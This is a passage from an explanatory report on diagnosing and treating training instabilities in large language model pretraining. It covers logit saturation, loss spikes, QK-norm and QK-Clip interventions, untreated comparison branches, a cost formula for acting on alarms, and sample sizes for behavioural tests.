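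The team settled the architecture, optimiser and routing of its current 535-billion-parameter model in advance and tested them on a series of smaller models. Training started in August 2026 and will cover 18 trillion tokens. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team published a prediction of the final benchmark score, based on runs 300 times smaller. Hall called the run almost boring, and by early September it was matching the team's predictions.

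This is encouraging, but the comparison between the two models isn't controlled. Between the two runs, the team grew from one full-time employee to ten and changed its hardware, software and model design. Pretraining isn't due to finish until 1 December, so problems could still appear. Even if the loss closely matches the prediction, some of the model's components may be unresponsive, because internal faults don't always show up in the loss. The run is useful for research mainly because outsiders can follow it as it happens and check the design and predictions against the result.

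Tests on smaller models can miss problems that appear at larger scale. The AliceAI developers chose their learning rate by extrapolating from small runs, but their first large trial had a sharp loss spike that had not occurred in any of the smaller models. They needed a preliminary run at a larger scale to find the fault.

Choosing a method before the run still has two advantages. A developer can first compare small models with and without it, which is rarely possible in the middle of a large run. Every checkpoint also uses the method, so a change in test results between checkpoints can't come from a mid-run repair. When a team adds QK-norm halfway through, the later model computes attention differently, and earlier test results become a weaker guide to its behavior.

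QK-Clip falls between the two approaches. Moonshot installed it before training, but it changed only the heads that crossed the limit, and it later became inactive.

### From a warning to repeated tests

A developer could use the following sequence to combine these methods with the monitors described earlier. No developer is known to have published the full sequence.

| Step | Documented practice | Inference |
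|---|---|---|
| Warning | Motif Technologies and Moonshot track the largest logits, and DeepSeek's detector reacts to loss spikes | Add the share of clamped values |
| Confirmation | Outside researchers measure saturation in finished open models | Measure it in a saved checkpoint before acting |
| Intervention | QK-Clip, Anticipatory Routing and added QK-norm | Start with the narrowest and most easily reversed change |
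| Untreated branch | Xie and colleagues used one in small models | Run a short one for a large model |
| Behavioural tests | Developers test selected checkpoints | Repeat the tests on both branches after each intervention |

To confirm a warning, the developer would run the saved checkpoint on a fixed set of texts and on the batch that triggered the warning, then check whether the slopes are near zero and whether the component is making mistakes. A saturated attention head that gives nearly all its weight to the right token needs no correction. The developer should also repeat the calculation in a more precise number format, because a problem that disappears at higher precision comes from the arithmetic.

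There may be little time to confirm the diagnosis before treating the fault. In one of the small runs, the alarm went off at step 600 and the untreated model collapsed at step 700. When a fault develops that quickly, the developer can save a checkpoint, apply a temporary treatment at once and confirm the diagnosis in parallel.

The untreated branch starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same data in the same order, so the treatment is the only planned difference. It has to run long enough to show whether the alarm was correct. In another of the small experiments, the untreated model ran for at least 1,500 steps after its alarm without failing, so a 500-step branch would have made the alarm look false.

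In a run like Marin's, planned to last about three months, such a branch would occupy all the hardware for most of a day if it covered 1% of the training. If a developer ran one after each of ten alarms, the run would take 10% longer. Checking a checkpoint on a few thousand texts takes far less compute, so it makes sense to do that first and run branches only for confirmed problems. A developer who can't spare the hardware for even one large branch could use a smaller model of the same design, though it might not reproduce the fault.

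Whether to act on an unconfirmed alarm depends on the odds. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, e the chance that the treatment works, L the compute that a failure would waste and C the cost of the treatment. Acting saves compute on average if

p × e × L > C.

At the rates in the forecasting study described earlier, only about one alarm in ten would be real, so p is about 0.1. If a treatment works half the time and a failure wastes 20% of the run, treating an alarm saves at most 1% of the run on average. Using Anticipatory Routing for 5% of the steps would add about that much to the run.

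A false alarm may do very little harm. Xie and colleagues tried their monitor on one run with no fault. The alarm went off at step 5,000 and permanently switched on QK-norm, and the final loss was within a few hundredths of that of a model with QK-norm from the start. But this was one small model, and they compared only the loss. Any treatment may also change behaviour that the developer has already tested, which would leave the developer knowing less about the model, and the formula leaves out this harm. QK-Clip is safer than QK-norm in this respect because it stops acting once the logits fall.

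Repeating the behavioural tests on both branches would show whether the treatment changed anything that matters for release, but small changes take many samples to detect. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a developer needs about 2,300 independent prompts per branch. The developer should also compare two untreated branches trained on different data orders. If they differ from each other as much as the treated branch differs from either, the treatment had no detectable effect on that behaviour.
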